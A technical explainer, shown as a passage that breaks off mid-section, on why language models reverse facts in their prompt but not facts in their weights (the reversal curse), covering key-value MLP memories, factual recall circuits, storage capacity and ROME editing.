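# What the difference between facts in context and facts in weights shows about how transformers store knowledge

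## The gap between facts in context and facts in weights

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can draw on a fact from either of two places. One is the prompt, or context: the text that the model is processing at the moment. The other is the model's weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that training sets and that then stay the same from one prompt to the next. A user can type a sentence into the prompt, or a developer can train the model on that sentence. Researchers have found that the choice matters a good deal for what the model can do with the fact afterwards, and they treat the difference as a clue to how transformers store knowledge. (Transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models.)

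The sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" states an invented fact. The fact is context-supplied when that sentence is in the prompt. It is weight-stored when the prompt does not contain it and the model can use it only because training changed the parameters. Two queries test whether the model can use the fact. The forward query gives the name and asks what Daphne Barrington directed, and the reverse query gives the film and asks who directed it. In both queries, the name is called the source because it comes first in the training sentence, and the film is called the target.

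A model usually answers both queries when the sentence is in its prompt, but a model trained on the sentence, and on nothing that puts the film first, usually answers only the forward one. This failure, known as the reversal curse, is the clearest case of a wider gap. Models draw inferences better from facts in context than from the same facts stored in weights.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

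A transformer works on tokens, short strings of characters that usually cover a word or part of a word. Its basic task is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which grows wherever the model gave the true next token a low probability. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss; this shift is a gradient update. Developers first train on an enormous body of text, which is pretraining. They can then continue on a smaller, chosen set of documents. That second stage is fine-tuning, and it is the usual way to put someone like Daphne Barrington into a model's weights.

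A transformer keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. The vector starts out representing little more than the token itself, and a series of blocks then adds to it. Each block contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. If an earlier sentence mentioned Daphne Barrington, a head at the end of the question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" can copy information from that mention. Each block also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes every position separately. After the last block, the model computes the next-token probabilities from the vector at the final position.

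A fact given in the context is present as vectors at particular earlier positions, where attention heads can read them. A fact stored in the weights has no position in the prompt and exists only as a change in how the blocks transform vectors. The model must retrieve it using whatever the question contains.

### The reversal experiments

The name "reversal curse" and the Daphne Barrington example both come from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit exactly one person, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the result. Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, because the researchers hoped the model would learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had thirty paraphrases for each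 order used. They then tested the model with questions and sentence openings that were not in the training data, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

For GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the largest version, the scores were these:

| How the fact was stated | Fact in weights, same order | Fact in weights, reverse order | Fact in prompt, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
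| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, since a short name is easier to reproduce word for word than a long description. The scoring does not explain the zeros as easily. A model might still associate a film with its director too weakly to produce the name, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability that the fine-tuned models assigned to the correct name after the description, and compared it with the probability of a random wrong name from the same data. Across four model sizes and three training runs each, no run showed a statistically significant difference. In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name was slightly less probable than the wrong one. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" had not made her a more likely answer to the reverse query than any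 other invented celebrity.

With the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size scored between 96.67% and 100% on reversals. The comparison with fine-tuning is somewhat uneven, because the prompt placed the relevant sentence directly before the question and added three worked examples of the task, while fine-tuning mixed ninety facts together and the models got no such help at test time. Not every transformer reverses prompted facts well, either. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested small GPT-2-type models on father-and-son sentences and treats their preference for the wrong name as a reversal curse within the context. The gap therefore applies to models that can already use their prompts well.

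Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to fix the failure. They varied the learning rate, batch size and model size, switched from GPT-3 to Meta's Llama-1, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. They also replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero. In a separate experiment, they used instructions instead of facts about celebrities. They trained some Llama-1 models on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" and others on instructions that gave the answer before the question, then tested all of them on the questions alone. Accuracy was above 80% for models trained with the question first and below 7% for those trained with the answer first, which the researchers attributed to chance.

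These results all come from fine-tuning on synthetic sentences, which the paper lists as a limitation. It cites concurrent work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found the same complete failure to recall facts in the reverse direction.

The evidence from real facts is less conclusive. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities and got a correct answer 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative. They did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, and a small change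 of wording might have raised the score. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

For anyone repeating the celebrity test on a chatbot, *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* advises asking for the parent first, then asking the reverse question in a separate conversation where the child's name doesn't appear. In a single conversation, the first exchange would put both names in the prompt, so the second question would test recall of a fact in context rather than one stored in the weights.

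The original fact must also answer the reverse query. "Daphne Barrington is a director" does not justify "a director is Daphne Barrington". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore writes the trained fact as A R B, where R is the relation, and the reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. If R has no valid inverse, a model that does not swap A and B has made no mistake. The invented celebrities meet this requirement because each description belongs to one person. The parent questions meet it less well because a parent may have several children, and the model got ten attempts per question partly to allow for siblings.

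### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

A fairer comparison gives the model the same material in training and in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in the prompt, where the model had to find the relevant sentence among many others. They shortened only the largest datasets for the prompt. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to a fixed set of options.

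On the celebrity reversals, the model with the documents in its prompt performed nearly at ceiling, while the fine-tuned model scored near zero, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four names. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description said. Daphne Barrington's name had appeared only at the start of sentences. The names of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders had also appeared at the end, where the model had to predict them, so it chose those names over hers. Part of the near-zero score thus comes from a general bias toward names the model had learned to output.

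The habit does not explain the whole gap. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) still found the gap in the later Gemini 2.5 Flash. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed the celebrity reversals even with sixteen attempts per question, although its training had included producing every name without a description. It did best when it had the facts in its prompt.

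The size of the gap depends on the material. Lampinen and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a hundred comparisons between nonsense entities, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", either in training or in the prompt, and tested whether it then judged glon to be less or more dangerous than femp. The model still did better with the comparisons in the prompt, but by a smaller margin. The gap seems to be smaller partly because the model does worse with nonsense words in the prompt. Its performance from the prompt also fell markedly when the researchers replaced the names in the celebrity test with nonsense words.

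Adding the reversals to the training data removes most of the difference. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the celebrity documents, then fine-tuned on both the documents and the inferences. Reverse accuracy rose to about the level reached with the documents in the prompt. GPT-3's 96.7% on descriptions that preceded names also supports this. Weights can store a link from a film to its director when some training sentence runs in that direction, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

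### Three explanations of the gap

These experiments record answers and probabilities, and at least three accounts of what training leaves in the weights would produce the same record.

One possible explanation is that training never stores the reverse fact. Berglund and colleagues sketch how this could happen. A gradient update on the training sentence may change the model's representation of Daphne Barrington to include information about the film. It would make sense to add information about her to the representation of the film as well, but the update doesn't have to do this, because the loss depends only on predicting the film from the name. If this is right, the model should be able to reverse the fact only where training has made it predict the name from the film, and every other method of eliciting the name should stay at chance. The flat probabilities in the GPT-3 experiment weakly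 support this account. They don't settle it, because the researchers prompted the model with the description and would have seen the same result if the reverse fact was stored but such prompts failed to retrieve it.

**The reverse fact was written, but the query cannot reach it.** *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether a reverse fact is available and whether it is reachable. Evidence for this account would be a change to the question, or to the model's internal state while it processes the question, that brings out "Daphne Barrington" without further training on her and without supplying her name. A multiple-choice question supplies the name, so the model can recall what each listed director made and pick the match. Long written-out reasoning can also introduce the name. In a successful example from Chaudhry and colleagues,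 the model recited one invented celebrity after another and compared each description with the one in the question. Both methods need only the forward fact. The thirty facts that GPT-3 saw in both orders are weak evidence against the reachability account. If the model had lacked only the ability to retrieve a stored fact in the reverse direction, those examples might have taught it, though thirty may be too few.

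**The storage format is inherently directional.** In the lookup account of MLP layers, a stored fact is a pair made of a key, the pattern that an input must match, and a value, the content that the layer then returns. If the name is the key and the film is the value, the entry works in only one direction, just as a phone book sorted by name doesn't help you look up a number. Better training could still produce a model that answers both queries, but only by storing two entries. This account can therefore be tested on a model that already succeeds in both directions. If editing the forward fact leaves the reverse answer unchanged, and the internal activity behind the two answers is no more alike than for unrelated facts, the format is probably directional. Reversals that emerge without any reverse training would be evidence against this account. Lampinen and colleagues did see some above chance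 when the facts belonged to a larger, connected structure, though the model may have reached the answer through other facts in that structure.

The accounts can overlap, since a directional format combined with training in one direction would explain why the reverse fact was never stored in the weights. But they imply different remedies. If the fact is missing, the model needs different training data or a different objective. If the fact is stored but out of reach, the model needs a better route to it from the question. A single record that serves both directions would probably require a different architecture.

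## How a fact is looked up in the weights

If a weight-stored fact works like an entry in a phone book sorted by name, some part of the transformer must match "Daphne Barrington" and return the film. Researchers have mostly looked for that part in the MLP layers. These layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer block, and their formula has the form of a lookup.

### Keys and values in an MLP layer

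An MLP layer takes the vector x at one token position and, apart from constant terms, computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ.

The sum runs over the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as numbers in x. Neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both vectors learned in training. The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points in much the same direction as the key. The function f turns this product into a coefficient. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer multiplies each value by its neuron's coefficient, sums the results and adds the total to the residual stream. With ReLU, a neuron whose key does not match x contributes nothing.

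In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys in a trained model match. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, ran the model over its training sentences, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that gave each neuron its largest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings.

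In the lower nine layers, most patterns concerned wording, often just the last word. One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers concerned meaning more, and a key in the last layer matched passages about television shows. Similarly, deleting the last word of a sentence beginning changed the coefficients more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had a smaller effect in the upper layers.

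The researchers also tested whether a neuron's value predicts the token that follows the pattern in its key. They multiplied each value by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, then compared the top-scoring token with the word that actually followed in the training example that activated the key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 upward agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some neurons therefore pair a pattern with its continuation, as the lookup account requires, but they are a small minority.

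Other measurements in the paper fit the phone book comparison less well. A typical input gave nonzero coefficients to between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or hundreds at once. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's total output was not ranked highest by any single neuron. The paper's example keys match phrases and topics, and none matches a particular person or film. The evidence is also mostly correlational, because Geva and colleagues recorded which inputs went with high coefficients but did not switch neurons off to see which predictions the model lost. The key-value reading is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer with the same formula and division into keys and values.

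### Why the lookup runs one way

The smallest case that shows the direction of a lookup needs four entities and vectors of four numbers. Let A₁ be Daphne Barrington and B₁ her film, and let A₂ be a second invented director with a film B₂. Each entity gets an axis of its own:

A₁ = e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), A₂ = e₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), B₁ = e₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), B₂ = e₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1).

The product of a column vector B and a row vector Aᵀ is a matrix that turns A into B. Adding one such product per fact stores both facts in a single matrix:

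M = e₃e₁ᵀ + e₄e₂ᵀ.

M has a 1 in row 3, column 1 and another in row 4, column 2. All its other numbers are zero. For the forward query, the model multiplies M by the vector for Daphne Barrington:

M e₁ = e₃(e₁ᵀe₁) + e₄(e₂ᵀe₁) = e₃ · 1 + e₄ · 0 = e₃.

The result is her film. For the reverse query, it multiplies M by the vector for the film:

M e₃ = e₃(e₁ᵀe₃) + e₄(e₂ᵀe₃) = e₃ · 0 + e₄ · 0 = 0.

An MLP layer behaves the same way if it has two neurons, one with key e₁ and value e₃ and the other with key e₂ and value e₄. The film's vector matches neither key, so neither neuron contributes.

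M contains the information needed for the reverse lookup, even though that lookup returns zero. Someone inspecting the matrix can see the 1 in row 3, column 1 and work back from the film to the director. This is equivalent to multiplying by the transpose Mᵀ, which swaps rows and columns: Mᵀe₃ = e₁. But the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, multiplies by M and never by Mᵀ. (Training multiplies by transposes to compute gradients, but answering a question doesn't involve that calculation.) The model can therefore fail to retrieve a reverse fact that someone inspecting its weights could recover.

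The reverse query needs a separate entry, e₁e₃ᵀ, which would put a number in row 1, column 3. The first entry can exist without it.

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, made this argument in 2023, soon after Berglund and colleagues published the reversal results. He described "A is B" as an entry in an asymmetric lookup table, where "B is A" would be a separate entry. His version also covers names that span several tokens. For "Daphne Barrington", an early attention head would copy "the previous token was Daphne" to the position of "Barrington". An MLP neuron at that position would fire only when both parts of the name were present. Its output weights would raise the probability of the first word of the film title and add information about the remaining words, which later heads would move to the positions where those words are predicted.

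The reverse query would need a neuron that fires at the end of the title, once early attention heads have gathered the title's earlier words there, and whose output favours "Daphne". That neuron shares no input or output weights with the first one. Nanda concluded that it would have been surprising if a model had reversed such facts automatically. He based this on how transformers generally compute rather than on measurements of the models that had failed, so his argument depends on the assumption that these models store the facts as entries of this kind. It would not apply in the same form if, for example, training had placed the learned vectors for the director and the film in related positions.

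*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) adds a second asymmetry. Many language models use one matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and another to turn final vectors into token scores, so the film has one vector when the model reads its title and a different one when the model is about to produce it. The toy example left this out because it gave each entity a single axis. With A as the director and B as the film, the entry for the forward fact is B_out A_inᵀ. Applying its transpose to the film as it appears in a question gives A_in(B_outᵀB_in). If the film's two vectors are unrelated, this is close to zero, and even the transpose would fail to retrieve the director. Some transformers use one matrix for both jobs and so lack this asymmetry.

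Matrices like M also appear in research on small transformers. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simplified model in which the following matrix replaces the MLP layer:

W = Σ log π(u | v) w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ.

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens v and u, where w_E(v) is the input vector of v, w_U(u) is the output vector of u, and π(u | v) is the probability that u follows v. The vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying W by w_E(v) gives approximately the right score for every possible next token. The probability that u follows v and the probability that v follows u appear in separate terms, and one can be high while the other is low. Because the vectors are only nearly perpendicular, a query without an entry returns a little noise instead of exactly zero. This would be consistent with the GPT-3 experiment, in which the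 correct name was no more probable than a random wrong one.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that any multiplication of a vector by a matrix can be read in two ways. In one reading, the matrix holds patterns, and each output measures how well the whole input fits a pattern. In the other, the matrix holds content, and each input number scales one stored row. Both readings give the same result, so a formula that looks like a lookup is not enough to show that a trained layer performs one. Beckmann proposes a measure that might show this. For one output feature, it divides the largest incoming weight by the sum of all incoming weights, ignoring signs. In M, the film B₁ receives the weights 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the ratio is 1 and a single input triggers the output. A feature that weighed four inputs equally would score 1/4, which suggests that the layer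 is combining inputs. Beckmann leaves testing the measure on a trained model to others, who would first have to separate out the features, since a single neuron usually helps represent several.

### Recall in three steps

Besides the lookup at the name, the model must use what the question asks about Daphne Barrington and produce the answer at the last position of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), combine these steps. It used about 1,200 queries per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those that the model answered correctly. The paper calls "Beats Music" the subject, "is owned by" the relation and "Apple" the attribute. The subject is whatever entity the query names, so it is the director in the forward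 query and the film in the reverse one.

Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early MLP layers add information about the entity, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. To see what the vector at that position contained, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix and looked at the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in the upper layers of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the fifty tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the average of the subject's input vectors, the share was only about 4% in GPT-2, so later parts of the model must add most of the information.

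Cancelling what ten consecutive early MLP layers added at the subject's last token cut the share of related words among the high-scoring tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when the attention output was cancelled instead. This supports a causal role for early MLP layers in enrichment. However, the high-scoring tokens come from reading an intermediate vector through the output matrix, which is an approximation and is least reliable in the early layers.

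Meanwhile, attention carries the relation to the final position. Evidence for this comes from attention knockout. Researchers stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over several neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced it by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject reduced it most in higher layers, by up to 60%. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the information about the subject does. Knockout intervenes directly on the flow of information between positions, but information can get around a block by moving to another position in an earlier layer, so the researchers blocked several layers at a time.

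Extraction comes last, when attention heads in the upper layers take the requested attribute from the enriched subject and add it at the final position. For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the final answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer. That share fell to 30.2% when the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the subject. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens favoured by the subject's vector, so the heads were not just passing on the top token. Extraction also depends causally on enrichment, since it fell by up to half when the researchers gave the attention layers a version of the subject's vector from before enrichment was complete. However, the researchers again had to read intermediate vectors through the output matrix to identify what the heads move as the answer itself.

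### The running example along this route

None of these experiments tested a model with a reverse query after it had learned only the forward fact. The following is therefore a prediction from the three steps, and it assumes that fine-tuning stored the fact as a one-way entry.

| Step | Forward query: "Daphne Barrington directed" | Reverse query: "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by" |
|---|---|---|
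| Enrichment | At "Barrington", keys match the full name, and their values add the film title to the vector. | At the end of the title, keys match its words and add general associations, perhaps with travel or science fiction. No key that matches the title has her name in its value. |
| Relation | "directed" reaches the final position and makes film titles more likely. | "was directed by" reaches the final position and makes names of directors more likely. |
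| Extraction | Heads take the title from her enriched vector. | Heads attend to the film, but its vector does not contain her name. |

The reverse query fails at enrichment, before the relation matters. The other two steps can work normally. If this is right, adding the missing information to the film's vector in the early layers should make the model produce "Daphne", with no change to the heads that extract it.

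Information about the subject reached the final position in the same range of layers whether the query named the subject or the relation first. Geva and colleagues found this by separately analysing queries that put the relation first, such as "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" However, blocking the relation had a larger and more widely spread effect in these queries, which they attribute to the special weight that GPT-type models give to the first token.

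For real people, a reverse lookup may also return little because the name is rare. The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* conjectures, without an experiment, that "Tom Cruise" calls up many facts because they help predict much text, while "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is so rare that learning what should follow it would barely improve a model's predictions. On this view, the reversal curse is a problem of knowledge lookup, not a sign of poor reasoning. Rarity could contribute to GPT-4's failures on celebrities' parents, but it can't explain the failures on invented celebrities, because each of those names appeared with its description in the fine-tuning data.

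### Several sources for one answer

Chughtai and colleagues found that an answer is usually a sum of several contributions, most of which could not produce it alone. The three steps, by contrast, suggest that the heads pick out one correct fact and deliver it. The researchers worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a small set of facts they wrote by hand. Their method, direct logit attribution, works because the last vector at the final position is the sum of everything that heads and MLP layers have added to it. The step from that vector to the logits, the token scores before conversion into probabilities, is almost linear, so researchers can calculate how much each component raised the score of a given token.

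Take the query "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". One set of candidate answers comes from the subject: France, Paris, iron. The relation supplies another: France, Pakistan, China. "France" is in both sets, so it collects support from both directions and wins. Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of component at work:

- Subject heads attend mainly to the subject and raise tokens connected with it.
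- Relation heads attend mainly to the relation and raise many possible answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- MLP layers at the final position also tend to raise answers of the right type.

Subject heads often contribute irrelevant facts. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raised the score for "basketball" considerably. This does little harm, since the relation in the prompt adds nothing to that score.

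Attribution measures what a component adds directly to a score, but misses effects that pass through other components first. Chughtai and colleagues therefore also intervened on the leading relation heads, replacing their activity with activity from other prompts. Performance did not fall on average, which indicates that these heads do not depend on the subject. In preliminary results, this independence seemed weaker in larger models.

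On the additive account, the relation heads and the MLP layers at the final position should still make directors' names more likely in the reverse query, because their contributions do not depend on the film. But the film does not make the contribution that would lift Daphne Barrington above the other names. The model should then give a name of the right type that has nothing to do with the question. Lampinen and colleagues saw this sort of error when their fine-tuned model kept choosing names it had learned to output.

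Chughtai and colleagues connect their findings to the reversal curse. The circuit they found consists of enrichment at A, followed by a head that attends to A and extracts B. Both components work only from A to B, so training on "A is B" would strengthen them without affecting any components that might lead from B to A. They call their evidence for this "indirect and suggestive", which is fair because they studied successful recall of familiar facts and did not compare the two directions of a newly trained fact.

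Attention heads also appear to store some facts, rather than only extracting what the MLP layers store. For each head, Geva and colleagues (2023) combined the weight matrices that determine what the head copies, and translated the result into a table that maps input tokens to output tokens. In about 30% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39% of GPT-J's, at least one head's table listed the answer among its top ten outputs for a token of the subject. One head, for instance, had a strong link from "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, and a few heads held hundreds of them. This evidence comes from reading the weights rather than intervening on the model, and the tables use plain token vectors, whereas a head in the running model would receive enriched ones.

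A single head can evidently hold both directions of an association. The strongest pairs in one GPT-2 head include Finland to Finnish and Finnish to Finland, as well as Chicago to Illinois and Illinois to Chicago. But these are common words that must appear in both orders throughout the training text, and each direction is a separate cell in the head's table. The pairs fit a lookup table with two entries at least as well as a store that works in both directions.

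Models may differ in how much factual knowledge they store in attention layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened separately on attention and MLP layers in several model families. In GPT-type models, the early MLP layers mattered most for recall, as earlier research had found. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, recall depended more on attention. This weakens the claim that transformers generally store facts in MLP layers. The argument about direction still largely holds, because an attention head also multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and never by that matrix's transpose.

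Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, followed the relation through individual heads in newer models, three from Meta's Llama family and one from Qwen. They gave each model a text with the names blanked out and had it fill them in, recording what each head added to the residual stream just before the model produced the second name. They then trained linear probes on these recordings. Linear probes are simple classifiers, used here to predict the relation, such as "child" or "part of", from the model's internal activity.

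Choosing among five relations, with five examples of each, the probes were right about 90% of the time when given the contributions of separate heads, and 75% to 87% of the time when given the combined attention state. When given only what the heads had taken from the last token of the first name, they were right about 65% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore comes from words outside the subject, which fits the second step of recall. In a harder test with sixteen relations, the probe for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model scored about 99% on "constellation" and 40% on "part of", on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Probes did worse on relations with many possible answers.

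Popovič and Färber describe this evidence as correlational. A probe can show that information about the relation is present without showing that the model uses it, and their method of tracing a decision back to heads and words explains the probe's decision, not the model's. Their set-up also bears on reversal, because it treats a relation and its inverse as different relations, which would be separate entries in a lookup table. When a text mentioned the object before the subject, the second blank called for the subject, and the inverse relation would have applied, so they rewrote the prompt to make the model recall the object instead.

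### How many facts an MLP can hold

The four-by-four matrix M stores two facts without interference because their keys are exactly perpendicular. At most four keys can be mutually perpendicular when each is a vector of four numbers. A language model stores far more facts than its vectors have numbers, so keys and values must overlap, and each lookup picks up some unwanted content from other entries, which theorists call cross-talk.

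Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, work out how many facts fit before cross-talk spoils the answers. A Hebbian memory is a matrix built like M, as a sum of values times transposed keys. The paper first shows that an MLP layer is equivalent to a memory of this kind in which the neurons' activations, written φ(x), take the place of the raw input. If B is the matrix of output weights, then MLP(x) = Bφ(x). For F inputs x₁ to x_F with outputs yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), let Σ̂ be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. As long as Σ̂ has an inverse,

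MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z), where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ(z).

The output for a new input z is a sum of the outputs for known inputs, each weighted according to how similar z is to that input. This follows because the average of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ equals BΣ̂, and multiplying by Σ̂⁻¹ gives B.

The formula compares z with the inputs x₁ to x_F, not with the outputs. If the known inputs are directors and the outputs are their films, a film used as a query is compared with the directors. But the identity holds for any MLP and any set of inputs that meets the condition on Σ̂, including an MLP that computes a general rule, so it can't show that a trained layer stores its facts one by one.

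Linking each of F keys to one of F values takes about log₂F bits per key. For example, a million facts with a million possible answers need roughly 20 bits each, or 20 million bits in total. If each parameter holds at most a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log F. Garcia and colleagues give explicit weights for an MLP whose parameter count is within a constant factor of this minimum.

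Their calculation uses the margin, which is the score of the correct value minus the score of the strongest wrong one. For vectors spread evenly in all directions, the smallest margin over all the facts is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md)),

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the vectors and C is a constant. The 1 comes from the correct entry and the second term is cross-talk. The margin stays positive as long as md is larger than C²F log F, and md is proportional to the number of parameters, so capacity grows at the best possible rate.

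This takes far fewer parameters per fact than giving each fact its own neuron. Such a neuron would need at least a key and a value of d numbers each, perhaps thousands of parameters for 20 bits, and a layer with 4,096 neurons could hold only 4,096 facts. An efficient layer has to spread each fact over many neurons and use each neuron for many facts. In 2020, Geva, Schuster and colleagues counted hundreds of active neurons, as one would expect in such a layer, but this doesn't prove that the layer stores facts efficiently.

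By the same count, an entry for the reverse direction takes as much space as a new fact. For facts that pair each director with exactly one film, the second entry adds no information, since the first already determines it. A store that the model could read in either direction would save the space that a key-value memory uses for the second entry.

Inside a transformer, even a positive margin may not be enough, because attention heads deliver an imperfect copy of the key. Garcia and colleagues showed this with a task where one key appeared among irrelevant tokens and the model had to return the matching value. They inserted MLPs that already returned the correct value for every exact key, but the complete model still made errors until the margin was clearly above zero. Adding more irrelevant tokens made the query noisier.

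These results concern MLPs that the researchers built or trained for the purpose and placed in single-layer transformers. In real language models, the vectors cluster instead of spreading evenly, which lowers capacity according to the paper's more general formula. Ordinary training also finds more compact solutions than the explicit constructions, the smallest of which needed about six to ten times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent on the same facts. The theory shows that a one-way key-value memory could store facts about as efficiently as possible, but not that a pretrained model's layers are organised that way.

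## What editing a single fact shows about where and how it is stored

Researchers can test the lookup account by changing a model's weights. If the model stores Daphne Barrington's film as a one-way entry keyed on her name, overwriting that entry should change the forward answer but not the reverse answers.

Model editing, in which researchers replace a chosen fact by adjusting a small part of the weights, makes this test possible. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The researchers first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, then wrote a new fact there.

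### Tracing a fact to a layer

To find the place, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the first run, the researchers record every internal vector. On the second, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer, "Seattle". On the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector, at a chosen position and layer, to its value from the first run. The restored vector's indirect effect is

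IE = P(answer | noise, one vector restored) − P(answer | noise).

A large value means that the vector carries enough information about the Space Needle to bring "Seattle" back.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what the MLP layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they restored early vectors but held the MLP layers at that token to their noisy output, vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, so those vectors seem to matter mainly as input to the MLP layers above them.

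Meng and colleagues concluded from this that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing a new entry

ROME changes W, the matrix of output weights in one middle MLP layer. It treats W as a memory that turns keys into values. A key here is the full list of neuron activations at one token position, not the weights of a single neuron. Let k_s be the key that appears at the last token of the subject, and v_new the output that would make the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

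Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_s)ᵀ, where Λ = (v_new − Wk_s) / ((C⁻¹k_s)ᵀk_s).

The symbols have these meanings:

- Wk_s is the layer's old output for the subject, so v_new − Wk_s is the change the edit has to make.
- C is the sum of kkᵀ over many ordinary keys k, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the edit away from directions that ordinary keys share.
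- Λ is the required change, scaled so that the subject's key produces exactly v_new.

The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Of all matrices that return v_new for k_s, Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the other stored pairs.

To find k_s, the researchers average the activations over a set of short random texts that end with the subject's name, so that the key depends little on what comes before the name. To find v_new, they keep the weights fixed and optimise the layer's output vector until the model gives the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were before, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit that places it in Paris.

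Multiplying Ŵ by an arbitrary key k shows when the edit takes effect:

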